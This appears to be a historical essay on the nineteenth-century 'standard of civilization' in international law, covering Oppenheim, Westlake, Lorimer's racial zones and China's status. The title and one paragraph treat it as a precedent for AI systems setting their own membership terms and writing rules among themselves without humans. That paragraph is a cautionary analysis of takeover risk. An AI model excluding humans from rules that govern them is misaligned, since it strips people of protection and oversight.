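# The nineteenth-century "standard of civilization" as a test for membership in international society, and as a precedent for AI systems that set their own terms of membership

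## What was the "standard of civilization", and what depended on it?

The "standard of civilization" was the test by which European and American lawyers and governments, from the early nineteenth century until 1945, decided whether a state was a full member of international society. No treaty set out its terms. A state that passed could expect other governments to respect its territory, courts and treaties as a matter of law. In countries that fell short, foreigners could claim exemption from local law, and a European power might take the land outright. According to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* (2014), the test served both to control entry to international society and to justify colonialism. Linklater (2016), in *The ‘Standard of Civilisation’ in World Politics*, argues that international lawyers invented the standard to defend a European right to colonize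 and control other societies, and that it included a claim to judge other ways of life and decide their future.

### Sovereignty, recognition and the Family of Nations

A state is sovereign when it holds supreme authority over its own territory. It makes the law there, its courts apply that law to the people present, and no outside government can overrule it. Oppenheim (1912), professor of international law at Cambridge, conceded in his textbook *International Law. A Treatise* that lawyers had never agreed on what sovereignty meant beyond "supreme authority". He was willing to call it divisible, because half-independent states plainly existed, such as Crete under Ottoman overlordship and San Marino under Italian protection. A government could keep its ruler, its army and its embassies and still lose authority over the foreigners in its territory.

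Sovereign states have no government above them, but they exchange ambassadors, sign treaties and follow customs about war and trade. States that accept common rules in dealing with one another form an international society, which nineteenth-century writers called the Family of Nations. The English jurist John Westlake, whom Linklater quotes, admitted that the family had "little organisation and few officers" and likened it to a circle of people who care about good manners and avoid anyone who lacks them.

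Oppenheim listed the members of international society as he saw them just before the First World War. The Christian states of western Europe came first, since international law had grown out of their customs and treaties. New Christian states in Europe joined as they appeared, and so did the former European colonies in the Americas, along with Haiti and Liberia. The Ottoman Empire entered by treaty in 1856. Japan's membership had been beyond doubt since the end of the nineteenth century. He called the position of Persia, Siam, China, Morocco and Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) "doubtful". He granted that all five were civilized states and that Abyssinia was Christian, but he thought their governments and peoples could not yet fully understand international law or carry it out.

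A new state entered the family of nations through recognition, the act by which an existing state shows that it will treat a political community as a state with rights under international law. A government can recognize another by formal declaration, or tacitly by sending an envoy or concluding a treaty. Spain's South American colonies, for example, declared independence in 1810, but for years no power recognized them. The United States did so in 1822, and Britain followed in 1824 and 1825, by which time Spain had plainly lost the ability to restore its rule.

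Oppenheim held that a state acquires international rights only through recognition, a position lawyers call the constitutive theory. He also held that no new state could demand recognition and no existing state had a duty to grant it, so governments could treat the decision as a matter of policy and attach conditions. At the Berlin Congress of 1878, the powers recognized Bulgaria, Montenegro, Serbia and Romania on condition that none of them impose religious disabilities on its subjects. In Oppenheim's view, a breach would not cancel the recognition but would give the powers a right to intervene.

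Oppenheim named three conditions for admitting a new state to the family of nations. It had to be a civilized state in constant contact with the members, it had to accept international law for its future conduct, and the existing members had to agree to receive it. He thought the third condition too obvious to require comment, but it meant that a government could reform its courts, sign every treaty on offer and still be refused admission, with no judge to hear an appeal. According to *A Conceptual History of Recognition*, a study of British legal thought, jurists used recognition to build a hierarchy of political communities, which made it easier for those at the top to exploit those at the bottom.

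### What a state stood to lose

Oppenheim held that the law of nations rested on the consent of its members, so it contained no rules on how they should treat outsiders. He wrote that Christian morality ought to govern such dealings, but that actual practice was frequently "arbitrary and barbarous", and that members acted toward outsiders by "discretion, and not International Law". In practice, the effects of being an outsider differed a good deal between courts, treaties and land.

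In countries with elaborate states of their own, Europeans commonly refused to answer to local judges and took their disputes to their own consuls, an exemption known as extraterritoriality. Linklater explains that the basic test of a civilized state was whether it could and would protect the life, liberty and property of European travelers and traders. Where Europeans doubted this, they would not submit to its courts. The practice could continue even after a state was formally admitted to the family of nations. When Oppenheim published his second edition, 56 years after the Ottoman Empire's admission, foreigners there were still under the exclusive jurisdiction of their consuls. He called this an anomaly and expected it to disappear once the empire's courts gained the confidence that Japan's had.

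Treaties gave an outsider a partial legal existence. When China or Persia signed a treaty or received an ambassador, the other party accepted that it had legal rights for that purpose. On other matters, and especially in war, the Christian powers treated it as they saw fit. But outsiders had obligations too. According to HKW's *Das Mass der Zivilisation*, an essay from a Berlin arts center, states without full sovereignty had no part in making rules such as those of "free trade", yet European governments treated resistance to the rules as an offense that could justify war. When the Chinese government tried to suppress the opium trade, Britain claimed that its war against China was lawful.

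For land, the legal test was statehood rather than membership in the Family of Nations. A power could acquire territory by occupation, which meant taking possession and setting up an administration, only if the territory belonged to no state. Oppenheim insisted that this protected every state, including one wholly outside the Family of Nations. A power could therefore get Chinese or Persian land only by conquest or by cession, a transfer from the government that held it. But in his view, peoples with a tribal organization need not count as states, so their land was open to occupation even though they lived on it.

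The inhabitants' consent made no legal difference. Oppenheim thought they usually did not understand the agreements European agents brought them, and that even where they did, the agreements had "a moral value only". An occupying state also did not have to control the whole area from the start. By making a chief accept its "protection", it obtained a provisional claim that kept rival powers out until it was ready to occupy the area. Occupation did not in itself transfer private property, but the new sovereign could impose any burden on its new subjects, up to and including confiscation.

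A ruler whose state failed the test of civilization still had a state, though others could threaten it, defeat it or take its territory by treaty. Under international law at the time, a chief in the African interior had no sovereign territory.

### From the 1830s to decolonization

The word "civilization" is newer than the law to which jurists attached it. In *The Standard of Civilization*, the historian Perry Anderson dates the noun's first traceable use to 1757, in a text by the father of the French revolutionary Mirabeau. By the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815, European writers distinguished their own states from the rest of the world mainly by civilization rather than Christianity, although religion remained part of what they meant by the word.

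In 1836 Henry Wheaton, a former American envoy to Prussia, published *Elements of International Law*, which became a benchmark for the new profession and was translated into several languages. He wrote that the law of nations, with few exceptions, applied only among the "civilized and Christian people of Europe" and their descendants overseas. The Ottoman admission of 1856 broke the law's link with Christianity, at least on paper. Anderson observes that by 1873, when jurists founded the Institute of International Law at Ghent, civilization alone was a sufficient criterion. The Scottish jurist James Lorimer published the most systematic ranking of peoples in 1883 and 1884.

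At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, which followed immediately, European governments settled how they would open Africa to their commerce and recognize one another's claims there. No African took part. By contrast, China, Japan, Persia, Siam and the Ottoman Empire attended the general peace conference at The Hague in 1899 alongside the European states, the United States and Mexico. But attending did not give a state equal standing. Oppenheim mentioned that China, Persia and Siam had attended in the same passage in which he declined to count them as full members.

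After the First World War, the victors wrote the idea into their new institutions. The Covenant of the League of Nations described the government of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" as a "sacred trust of civilisation", and the statute of the League-era world court referred to principles of law recognized by "civilized nations". The colonies that the League supervised could eventually become members, but according to E-IR, an online publication on international relations, most people at the time thought that colonies in Africa, Asia and the Pacific would need many decades, if not centuries, to get there. The earliest dissent came from the Americas, where governments meeting at Montevideo in 1933 defined a state by its population, territory, government and capacity to deal with other states, with no mention of civilization.

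The test collapsed after 1945, when the right of self-determination opened membership to nearly all peoples. But the Statute of the International Court of Justice still refers to "civilised nations", and Tzouvala, in *Capitalism As Civilisation*, describes how teachers of international law train students to read the passage as if the phrase were absent.

### An unwritten test and its historians

Nobody ever codified the criteria for being civilized, although jurists of the period codified much else. Oppenheim listed a series of draft codes of international law from 1861 onward, and the Hague conferences turned the rules of land warfare into a convention. According to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, the contrast between civilized and barbarian peoples is old and found in many cultures, but the standard took its modern form in the nineteenth century, primarily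 as a European legal term. In practice, Europeans generally defined it by the forms of government prevailing in Europe at the time. Candidates for membership therefore had to meet criteria that kept changing, and had no text they could cite to those judging them.

Tzouvala concludes from this history that "civilization" was a way of arguing that tied how much legal standing a community received to how it governed itself, rather than a single legal concept. In her reading, such arguments alternate between doubt that non-Western peoples could ever qualify and a promise that they would after the right reforms. She argues that those reforms always meant the institutions of capitalism, a stronger claim than most historians of the standard need to make. But the alternation she describes explains how the same lawyers could offer admission and keep postponing it.

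Scholars came to the subject late. Two world wars, the Depression and the Holocaust had discredited the language of civilization for much of the twentieth century, as E-IR notes. In 1984 Gerrit Gong published *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society*, which made the test a subject of study in its own right. Gong compared international society to a club. In a passage that E-IR's *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies* quotes, he remarked that anyone who has tried to join one understands that "certain standards distinguish" those who are invited from those who are not. The comparison captures the members' discretion but understates the stakes, because societies that were turned away could lose control of their courts or land.

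Gong's subject was taken up by the English School, a tradition in international relations that studies states as members of a society with shared rules as well as rivals for power. Its writers have used the standard to retell particular encounters between Europe and other societies, and to criticize their own tradition for neglecting colonialism. Zheng (2025), a response to Anderson's essay published in a Chinese journal, argues that neither Anderson's theme nor his criticism of international law's Western bias is original, but credits him with exposing the imperialism in the law's underlying logic.

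The case also interests people who write about advanced AI because of how the members behaved toward one another. The colonial powers were armed rivals, but they kept rules among themselves. At Berlin they agreed to notify each other of new occupations on the African coast. Britain signed treaties with Germany in 1886 and 1890, Portugal in 1890, Italy in 1891 and France in 1898 on spheres of influence, areas where only one power could later expand. Oppenheim counted these as international treaties, but in the same chapter he denied legal force to agreements with the people who lived there. One hope about AI is that competing systems would need laws, and that those laws would also protect humans. The competing powers in Africa did need laws, but they wrote them without the inhabitants.

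## What did a state have to show to count as civilized?

Nobody codified the standard, so historians have worked out its requirements from what lawyers and governments wrote and did. The best-known list is Gong's, which has five requirements. Prott (1987), in a review of Gong's book, sets them out and notes that they describe the standard "in its most highly developed form". They probably fit the last decades of the century better than the first.

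### Gong's five requirements

To count as civilized, a state had to guarantee the basic rights of life, dignity and property, and freedom of travel, commerce and religion, especially for foreigners. Foreign merchants needed to know that local officials would not seize their goods and that they could reach their customers, and missionaries needed permission to preach. Because the emphasis was on foreigners, a ruler who protected them but mistreated his own subjects could still meet much of the requirement.

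European states asked less of one another. In chapters published in 1894 and reprinted in *The Collected Papers of John Westlake on Public International Law*, Westlake (1914) explains that a foreigner in a European or American country normally had to accept the local courts as he found them. His government could object if they discriminated against him or flagrantly denied him justice. Haiti once imprisoned an American named Van Bokkelen for debt. Haitian debtors could win release by handing over their property to their creditors, but Van Bokkelen could not because he was a foreigner. The United States complained of the unequal treatment and got him released. In China, Britain did not accept equal treatment as enough and refused to let Chinese courts try British merchants at all.

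Gong's second requirement was **an organized bureaucracy that ran with some efficiency and had some capacity for self-defense**. Diplomats needed this because a treaty signed in the capital had little effect if the governor of a port could ignore it. Traders needed police and a working customs house. European governments also wanted the state to be able to hold its territory, since they could end up fighting one another over it if the state collapsed. Even where consuls had their own courts, they commanded only small forces, and Westlake observed that their jurisdiction depended in the long run on the support of the local government.

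A civilized state had to follow the accepted rules between states, including the laws of war. At home, it had to maintain courts, codes and published laws that guaranteed justice to both natives and foreigners. Merchants wanted to know in advance how a court would treat a contract or a bankrupt debtor. Diplomats wanted treaties kept and, in wartime, some assurance about prisoners and neutral ships. According to Prott, Gong counted a judiciary independent of the executive among the minimum conditions. Foreign powers enforced these conditions through capitulations, the agreements that granted extraterritoriality, until they were satisfied with the country's institutions.

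To count as civilized, a state had to maintain adequate and permanent means of communicating with other governments. A resident envoy in the capital could raise a complaint about a seized cargo the same week, while a government without one had to send a special mission or a warship. Resident envoys also reported on the country's politics, which mattered to governments competing there for influence.

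**Conformity to "civilized" customs.** Last, a state had to generally follow the norms of the societies that already belonged. Gong's examples of unacceptable practices are slavery, polygamy and suttee, the Hindu practice in which a widow burned herself on her husband's funeral pyre. This requirement is the hardest to explain by commercial need, since trade did not depend on customers' marriage customs. But Europeans who settled abroad wanted to live among people whose family life and sense of justice they recognized, and missionaries and reformers at home wanted the customs abolished as an end in itself.

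Gong saw that the reasoning was circular. The five requirements were the norms of liberal European civilization, so a country that followed other norms was uncivilized by definition. China, Japan and Siam had their own standards of civilization, which they had to compromise or give up to meet the European one.

### What the lawyers asked for

Lawyers of the period did not work from a list of five. Each proposed a general formula, and the formulas pick out different things.

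Oppenheim took a middle position. Some jurists, including the Swiss Bluntschli, held that international law covered every state, civilized or not, while others, such as the Russian Martens, confined it to Christian states. Oppenheim's first condition for admission was a civilization, not necessarily Christian, that enabled both the state "and its subjects" to understand the principles of international law and act on them. A government could hire legal advisers within a year, but educating a whole population would take a generation or more, and Oppenheim proposed no way to measure when it had happened. He also told the states still waiting that full membership "depends entirely upon their own efforts", which is hard to reconcile with his rule that existing members must consent.

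Westlake applied a more practical test to the peoples Europeans encountered overseas. He put aside mental and moral character, and even domestic and social habits, and asked whether a people could furnish a government under which Europeans could carry on the complex life they were used to at home and the local population would be at least as secure as before. He thought the Asian empires could, although Europeans there needed a partly separate legal system under their consuls. European states therefore made treaties with these empires, observed the laws of war toward them, and regarded their territory as held by the same kind of title as their own. Westlake thought most of the peoples Europeans had met in Africa and the Americas could not furnish such a government.

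Passing this test did not bring full membership. To explain why European states trusted one another's courts, Westlake turned to the habits he had left out of the test. Europe and America, he wrote, shared monogamous marriage, respect for women, similar laws and a common literature. An educated person from one of these countries did not feel a stranger in the houses, schools, law courts or theaters of another. China, Japan, Persia, Siam and Turkey had civilizations too, but different ones. Westlake thus required effective government for the lower status and cultural likeness for full membership. He accepted that a state could stand between the two, and wrote that international society could admit outsiders to parts of its law but not all of it.

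William Edward Hall, an English lawyer whose treatise on international law first appeared in 1880, was more concerned with whether a state accepted the law. He assumed that states of European civilization were already bound by it. Any other state had to join the law-governed countries through some act, agreed to by at least some of them, that left no doubt that it accepted the law as a whole. Hall did not think signing European-style treaties or exchanging permanent embassies was enough, because a government could do both while remaining ignorant of the law or rejecting it.

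The Cambridge lecturer Lawrence (1900) wrote in *The Principles of International Law* that a state needed "a certain, or rather an uncertain, amount of civilization". He also required a fixed territory, which ruled out nomads, and a certain size, which ruled out places like Pitcairn Island, with its few score inhabitants. He thought no general rule was possible beyond that. He wrote that the leading powers judged each application from a state "hitherto accounted barbarous" on its merits, and would refuse a state that was not sufficiently like themselves in organization and ideas. He described admission as a testimonial of good conduct and respectability.

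These differences could change whether a country qualified. A government that protected foreigners well but had never clearly accepted international law would have passed Westlake's test of government and failed Hall's. If its officials knew the law thoroughly but its people did not, Oppenheim would not yet have admitted it. Lawrence would have asked what the great powers had decided. All four agreed that a country could not decide for itself whether it qualified.

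### Qing China around 1880

China is a good test case because by 1880 the Qing dynasty had dealt with European governments under treaties for almost four decades and had begun to change its institutions in response.

The Qing had promised the basic rights that Europeans wanted. After defeats by Britain and France, they signed treaties in 1858 and 1860 that let foreigners travel inland with passports and protected Christian missionaries and their converts. The government could not always enforce these protections. In 1870 a crowd in the port of Tianjin killed about twenty foreigners, including the French consul. The government executed men it held responsible, paid compensation and sent a mission to France to apologize. China could pass or fail the requirement to protect basic rights, depending on whether a judge gave more weight to the treaties and punishments or to the attacks. In Los Angeles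 in 1871, a mob killed some eighteen Chinese residents, but the United States was still considered civilized.

China met the second requirement most clearly. Officials recruited largely by examination governed several hundred million people. In 1864 the dynasty put down the Taiping rebellion, one of the deadliest civil wars in history, and by 1878 its armies had retaken most of Xinjiang in the far west. A customs service with foreign senior staff collected the tariff reliably. China had lost its wars against European powers and would lose to Japan in 1895, but Gong's list requires only some capacity for self-defense. Westlake counted China as civilized, though with a different civilization from Europe's, because it had an old and stable order backed by organized force.

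The third requirement has two parts. In foreign affairs, Qing officials had learned to use European law. The government sponsored a translation of Wheaton's textbook in the 1860s, and Oppenheim records that it later produced an official Chinese version of Bluntschli's code to guide its officials. It soon used this knowledge in Korea, a weaker neighbor. According to *Neither Li nor Law* (Yan 2023), China held settlements there under treaties from 1884, as part of an effort to use European international law to strengthen its traditional position there against Russia and Japan. These settlements resembled the ones that Europeans held in Chinese ports.

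China had a published code and a system for reviewing death sentences, so on a literal reading it had the "courts, codes and published laws" that Gong describes. But the code was mainly criminal and contained little on companies or commercial paper. County magistrates tried cases while also running the local administration and collecting taxes, and they could legally use torture to obtain confessions. By European standards these were serious failings, and foreign governments cited them as grounds for keeping their nationals out of Chinese courts. *Territorial Foundations of the Sovereign State in East Asia* describes extraterritoriality as a condition that the powers imposed because of China's "allegedly insufficient degree of civilization". "Allegedly" is fair, because the powers that benefited from the exemption also judged whether China still needed it.

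China had largely met the diplomatic requirement. Foreign ministers had lived in Beijing since 1861 and dealt with an office for foreign affairs, the Zongli Yamen. China opened a permanent legation in London in 1877 and others later. But the court could still treat diplomacy differently from European governments. In 1879 its envoy Chonghou signed a treaty that gave Russia part of the Ili valley, on the Central Asian frontier. A European government might also have refused to ratify the treaty, but the court went on to sentence Chonghou to death. The foreign ministers in Beijing protested, and the court reprieved him in 1880.

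China failed the test on customs because its law allowed a man to take concubines in addition to his wife, and wealthy households owned slaves. Brazil also allowed slavery, on a far larger scale, until 1888, yet it belonged to international society throughout. Gong's phrase "by and large" left room for such exceptions, and those applying the standard decided who received them.

International lawyers disagreed about China's status. Lawrence wrote that China, Japan and Turkey came formally under international law as soon as they expressed a wish to do so. Westlake placed China partly under international law, because much of its business with European states followed the ordinary rules but consular jurisdiction did not. Oppenheim, writing later, after another generation of Chinese diplomacy, still called its position doubtful. China's treaties and embassies would not have settled the question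 under Hall's test.

None of these men judged by a fixed scale. *Sovereignty and "Civilization" (2014)*, a study of international law in East Asia, finds that most Western lawyers of the century based their writings on current practice in international relations, so their opinions could change with events. In his edition of August 1900, while an international force was fighting its way to the besieged legations in Beijing, Lawrence added a footnote about China. He wrote that the powers admitted states they thought able to observe their rules, but "sometimes they are sadly deceived".

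### Reforming the state or becoming European

A government could meet some of these requirements by changing how it worked, without changing how its people lived. It could open legations, set up a foreign ministry, train an army, pay its officials regularly and order them to protect foreigners. China had done much of this by 1880, while most villagers went on farming, marrying and worshiping as before. Observers could also tell when such requirements had been met, for example by checking whether China had a minister in London.

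Legal reform required more than publishing a code and separating judges from tax collectors, which any government could do in its own way. Westlake wrote that Europeans would not feel safe under the administration of justice in China or Japan "even were they assured of its integrity", because it lacked the machinery to protect interests that arose from a foreign civilization. On this reasoning, an honest Chinese judge applying good Chinese law still fell short, since he also needed rules for the kinds of business that Europeans did. The obvious source was European codes, so a reforming government had to import much of the content of its law as well as improve its courts.

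To meet the requirement on customs, a country had to become European, at least in its family life. The abolition of slavery could be presented as a universal demand, and many non-Europeans had good reason to want it. Monogamy on the European model is harder to present as universal. No government could decree the broader likeness Westlake described, in which a visitor felt at home in the schools and theaters. Nor could a government set out to satisfy Lawrence's test of similar "organization and ideas", because the resemblance existed only if European governments saw it.

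The two kinds of requirement are harder to separate than they look from Europe. Even exchanging ambassadors, seemingly the most neutral item on Gong's list, meant that the Qing court had to give up its claim to rank above every other government. The court had traditionally received many foreign envoys as bearers of tribute to an emperor who had no equal, and it fought a war in 1859 and 1860 partly to keep resident ministers out of Beijing before it let them stay.

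## How did Victorian lawyers rank peoples, and who did the ranking?

Lawrence wrote only that the leading powers judged each candidate on its merits. In *The Institutes of the Law of Nations*, whose first volume appeared in 1883, James Lorimer ranked all the peoples of the world and gave each grade a legal status.

Lorimer (1818–1890) was professor of public law at Edinburgh and helped found the Institute of International Law. According to the British judge Gerald Fitzmaurice's *James Lorimer*, he came to law through philosophy. As a student in Germany he also studied chemistry, and he later said he had learned more law from the chemists than from the jurists. He believed that fixed laws governed societies as well as matter, and that reason could discover them. Simpson's *James Lorimer and the Character of Sovereigns* (2016) suggests that chemistry also gave him his taste for classification,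 and likens the result to "a sort of periodic table of states".

### Three zones of humanity

Lorimer divided humanity into three concentric zones and matched each to a form of recognition. He thought the differences between the zones could come from race or from the stage of development a race had reached.

| Zone | Form of recognition | Whom Lorimer placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Civilized | Plenary (full) political recognition | The states of Europe; their colonies, so far as people of European birth or descent lived there; the American states that had won independence from Europe |
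| Barbarous | Partial political recognition | Turkey, Persia, the other independent states of Central Asia, China, Siam, Japan |
| Savage | Natural, or "mere human", recognition | Everyone else |

The lists sort people by descent as well as by government. A European settler belonged to the first zone, but an indigenous person in the same colony did not. Only Asian states that had not become European dependencies qualified for the second zone, so on a strict reading the population of India fell into the third. Yet Lorimer praised the ability of the Indian press and thought India might develop a form of government unknown to European history. Liberia is in neither of the upper zones, although Oppenheim counted it as a member of international society.

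Plenary recognition meant that states trusted one another's legal systems. Each let its citizens come under the other's law and, as a rule, accepted the judgments of the other's courts. There were exceptions. For example, a German divorce did not free a couple who had married in France. Plenary recognition did not make states equal, either. Lorimer called it a "pointless farce" to treat Montenegro as the equal of Austria or Russia, and he wanted a state's rights to be proportional to its power.

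A partially recognized state could exchange envoys and sign treaties, but other governments accepted its law only for its own citizens within its own borders. Britain ran its consular courts in such states under the Foreign Jurisdiction Act of 1843. Lorimer placed these states midway between recognized and protected ones, but thought they deserved more than they got. European governments received China's ambassadors but excluded China from their conferences, where it could have raised its grievance against Britain over the opium trade. Lorimer saw no just ground for excluding it, provided that states voted in proportion to their weight.

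The law of nations did not apply in the third zone. Relations with its peoples came under natural law, which binds everyone because it follows from reason or human nature. In Lorimer's version, a people too distant for a civilized nation to help had a right to be left alone, and slavery, murder and even cannibalism did not by themselves entitle outsiders to interfere. But a civilized nation that could help was obliged to. It could "put wholly aside the proximate will of the retrograde race", meaning what the people wanted at the time, and assume that its own will was what they would want once they were civilized. It could lawfully go to war to set up this guardianship.

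Lorimer thought the main limit on guardianship was expense, since a guardian should not lose more progress at home than it brought abroad. He complained that one month of the Zulu war of 1879 had cost £1.5 million, enough to bring Scotland's learned institutions up to the best standard on the Continent.

### The will and the power to reciprocate

Lorimer used reciprocity to explain why a state belonged in one zone rather than another. A state claiming recognition had to create a reasonable presumption that it had the will and the power to give the same recognition in return. He held that a state which met these conditions had a right to recognition and that other states had a duty to grant it, a duty Oppenheim later denied. Lorimer thought that treating recognition as a courtesy left the law to "mere human caprice".

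He presumed that a state had the will unless something disproved it, because he believed that the golden rule was common to all humanity. But he applied a stricter test to states than to individuals. He thought Britain could safely give citizenship to Muslims, atheists and communists, because the state would stop any of them who acted against the rights of others. No higher authority could stop a state, so if one professed a creed that denied the rights of others, the rest had to "take it at its word".

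Plenary recognition had so far existed only between Christian nations, but Lorimer decided that Christianity was not a requirement. His test was whether a religion accepted that people outside it could learn God's law through their own reason and conscience. He thought that Christianity did, and that the religions of India did too, underneath ritual and superstition. For China he quoted a colleague at Edinburgh who had found nearly every moral precept of the Christian Scriptures in the Chinese classics. The remaining question for such countries was whether their ethical system worked well enough in practice to support a state.

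A religion failed the test if it claimed to be the only revelation of God's law, since its followers could then share no law with anyone else. Lorimer put Islam in this class, along with Judaism as the national religion of the ancient Jews. His remarks on the Jews of his own day, including the late prime minister Disraeli, are openly hostile.

He also applied the test to Europeans. He wrote that Protestant states had refused to recognize the Papacy even while the pope still ruled territory, and that Ireland's ties to Rome made it unsafe for England to recognize an Irish state. He passed the Catholic states of the Continent "without hesitation" because he believed Roman Catholicism was dying.

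Political creeds could disqualify a state too. Lorimer ruled out any monarchy that aimed at universal dominion, as he thought Napoleon's had, but he found none in 1883 that openly did so. When the French Convention ordered its generals in the 1790s to spread the principles of the Revolution by force, almost all the states of Europe withdrew their ambassadors. In his view, France regained its right to membership only when the monarchy returned. He ruled out anarchies because a country without a government had no will that others could test. He wrote that during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, Bismarck refused to negotiate a peace on the ground that France had temporarily ceased to exist. Lorimer added that other states would immediately stop recognizing Russia if the Nihilists, as contemporaries called its revolutionaries, ever took power.

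A state had the power to reciprocate if it could consent to an agreement and then carry it out. This power was the equivalent of a person's legal capacity to buy, sell or marry. Lorimer took the grounds for denying it from the law of persons, where a court may refuse to recognize someone's will because of childhood, imbecility or crime. He regarded "barbarians" of capable races as children who would grow up, and left it to physiologists to decide whether any race was permanently incapable. He classed the Barbary states of North Africa as criminals. He classed communism as a form of insanity because he thought it assumed impossible facts.

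Applied strictly, the test would have disqualified much of Europe. Lorimer thought neither one man nor one class could express the consent of a nation. Because he believed citizens' wills were unequal, he even counted universal suffrage with equal votes as government by a class. In principle, all such governments lay "under the permanent ban of international law". But he accepted the existing ones, because he thought no government was ever as bad as its principles, and he told diplomats to deal with them as they were.

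### The Ottoman Empire and Japan

Lorimer made no such allowance for Muslim states, although the European powers had already admitted one, the Ottoman Empire. Britain, France and Sardinia had fought beside it against Russia in the Crimean War, which ended in 1856 with a peace made at Paris. In Article 7 of the peace terms, which The Spectator printed that May, the rulers of Britain, Austria, France, Prussia, Russia and Sardinia declared the Ottoman government admitted to "the advantages of the public law and system (concert) of Europe". They also promised to respect the empire's independence and territory.

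Lawyers have argued ever since about what the article did. On the usual reading, it made the empire the first Muslim member of the family of nations. But the empire had exchanged envoys and made treaties with European governments for centuries, and some lawyers doubted that the article made any practical difference. Cobbing's *A Victorian embarrassment* (2017) points out that welcoming the empire implied it had full sovereign rights, which seemed incompatible with the consular jurisdiction that Oppenheim later called an anomaly.

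Lorimer was sure the powers had made a mistake. He wrote of the "bitter experience" of giving the rights of civilization to barbarians who could not perform its duties, and he doubted that the Turks belonged to the progressive races. His evidence was thin: he reported in a footnote that the people best placed to judge, especially Englishmen, praised Turkish peasants, even above their Christian neighbors, but condemned the upper classes. He also asserted that the Turks had never produced anyone distinguished in any intellectual pursuit.

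In 1856 the Ottoman government issued a Reform Edict that promised equal treatment to its non-Muslim subjects, and in 1876 it introduced a constitution. *What Kind of End for the Ottoman Empire?* counts both years among the turning points in the empire's transformation. Lorimer called the reforms dishonest, but he added that even if they had been sincere and had taken effect, they would not have improved the empire's international standing, because the Koran would still have stood between it and the rest of the world. He called the idea that Muslim states would qualify in time "nonsense".

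This is the weakest part of the scheme by his own standards. He excused European governments with bad principles by looking at their practice, but when a Muslim government behaved well, he treated this as a departure from its principles and held that it would always return to them. His argument also conflicts with his lists, which gave Turkey and Persia partial political recognition. Some twenty pages later, he wrote that Europeans must indefinitely confine political recognition to peoples whose religions had been reasoned out from nature.

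Japan did better. Lorimer wrote that if the Japanese kept up their present rate of progress for another twenty years, the question of their right to plenary recognition "may have to be determined". He was offering only to consider the question, in about 1903. He did not say what Japan would need to have done by then, although his test of will and power should have supplied the terms. Oppenheim judged that Japan was already a full member a few years before that date. According to *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, Japan made full use of the vague language of civilization in its campaign for membership, despite the lack of a clear standard.

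### How typical Lorimer was

Simpson calls the distinction between civilized and uncivilized states "fairly standard" for the century. Westlake, who helped Lorimer correct his proofs, and Oppenheim both drew it. Most of those who drew it were legal positivists, who held that law is what states have made or agreed to, and Simpson concludes that Lorimer's belief in natural law does not explain his ranking. But Simpson finds an "undiluted racial element" in Lorimer that some of his contemporaries lacked.

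Lorimer was also unusual in ranking the civilized states against one another. Simpson objects that Lorimer claimed to deplore equality and yet treated all civilized states as equal and all savages as equally savage. The objection holds for the third zone, where Lorimer put most of Africa and the Pacific into a single residual group and said only that one ought "perhaps" to separate the progressive races from the rest. It does not hold for the first zone, because he spent a long chapter on how to measure the relative value of states by their extent, wealth, culture and form of government.

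Lorimer sometimes sounds more tolerant. In a passage Fitzmaurice quotes, he asks whether Europeans ought to measure nations by how closely they approach European ideals. Judging Mongolian politics from a European point of view, he suggested, might be like analyzing Chinese with the grammar of French or German. But a few pages later he wrote that no one could assess a nation's claim to recognition without an absolute standard that applied to all races. He could tolerate different constitutions and customs as long as he could keep the test. Fitzmaurice doubts the standard itself, because an absolute standard can only be assumed. Deriving it would require a higher standard, which would then be the absolute one.

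Fitzmaurice calls partial recognition "alien to modern ideas", and Simpson rarely hears Lorimer's name at conferences and doubts that he was ever widely influential. Lorimer's work is therefore better evidence of how governments already treated other peoples than of where they got the idea. Britain, for instance, had run its consular courts under statute for forty years before Lorimer named the status that went with them.

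### The members as judges

Lorimer saw that the procedure was open to abuse. Recognition was always a transaction between one state and another, and it did not bind other states. Each state decided both what the requirements were and whether a candidate met them, so it could "twist both facts and law to the gratification of its passions or its prejudices".

He compared such a judgment with that of a prize court, which rules on ships captured in war. When a prize court decided against a foreign owner, his government could protest through its diplomats, but an unrecognized community had no diplomatic relations, so it could contest the judgment only by war. Arbitration might have provided a neutral judge, but according to Simpson, Lorimer ruled it out between civilized and uncivilized states because he thought uncivilized states lacked a rational will and would not obey the award.

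Lorimer looked for ways to limit the damage. Several powers could recognize a new state together, as they did with Romania in 1880, and the smaller states usually followed. This produced a more general decision, but governments had to negotiate it afresh each time. He also hoped that jurists could fix the conditions of statehood scientifically. Jurists would then define statehood as a legislature defines an offense, and each recognizing state, like a jury, would decide only whether the facts fitted. But this would have helped only if the jurists were more impartial than the governments, and Lorimer himself, though he wrote as a scientist, ranked the Turks on the word of English acquaintances.

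Lorimer most wanted a permanent organization. In lectures published after his death, he proposed a congress of European states, with a court attached and votes weighted by population, revenue and trade. Fitzmaurice credits him with foreseeing the League of Nations. Such a congress could have replaced many conflicting verdicts with one, but existing members would still have been judging outsiders. In the *Institutes*, Lorimer conceded that it might be futile to talk of a world legislature.

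Around 1900 another member of the Institute, Enrico Catellani of the University of Padua, thought that governments were moving in the opposite direction. In a gloomy survey of the new century, which Koskenniemi (2009) reports in *Sovereignty*, he described an increasing use of force to decide the fate of peoples and a law moving away from the ideals of justice and equality of fifty years before.

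## Why did lawyers come to think that recognition creates a state's rights?

Lorimer believed that a state which met his conditions had a right to recognition. In the first edition of his textbook, published in 1905, Oppenheim held that a state had no rights under international law until the existing members chose to recognize it. Both theories excluded most of the world from international society. Lawyers reached Oppenheim's position over about 150 years by changing their minds about where international law came from.

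### Vattel's society of all nations

Eighteenth-century writers generally started from natural law. The best-known treatise was *The Law of Nations*, which the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel published in 1758. He supposed that individuals without a government would be free and equal, with rights and duties they held simply as human beings. Nations have no government above them, so he argued that they stand in the same relation to one another. Any nation that governs itself without depending on a foreign power is therefore sovereign and belongs to the society of nations. Vattel wrote that a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant.

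A nation does not need to be admitted to a society of this kind. It has its rights from the moment it governs itself, and other nations can only respect or violate them. In principle, its religion does not matter. According to *Is Another World Possible?* (2026), a review essay on three histories of international law, Vattel included Muslim states in the family of nations, although he also portrayed them as untrustworthy aggressors.

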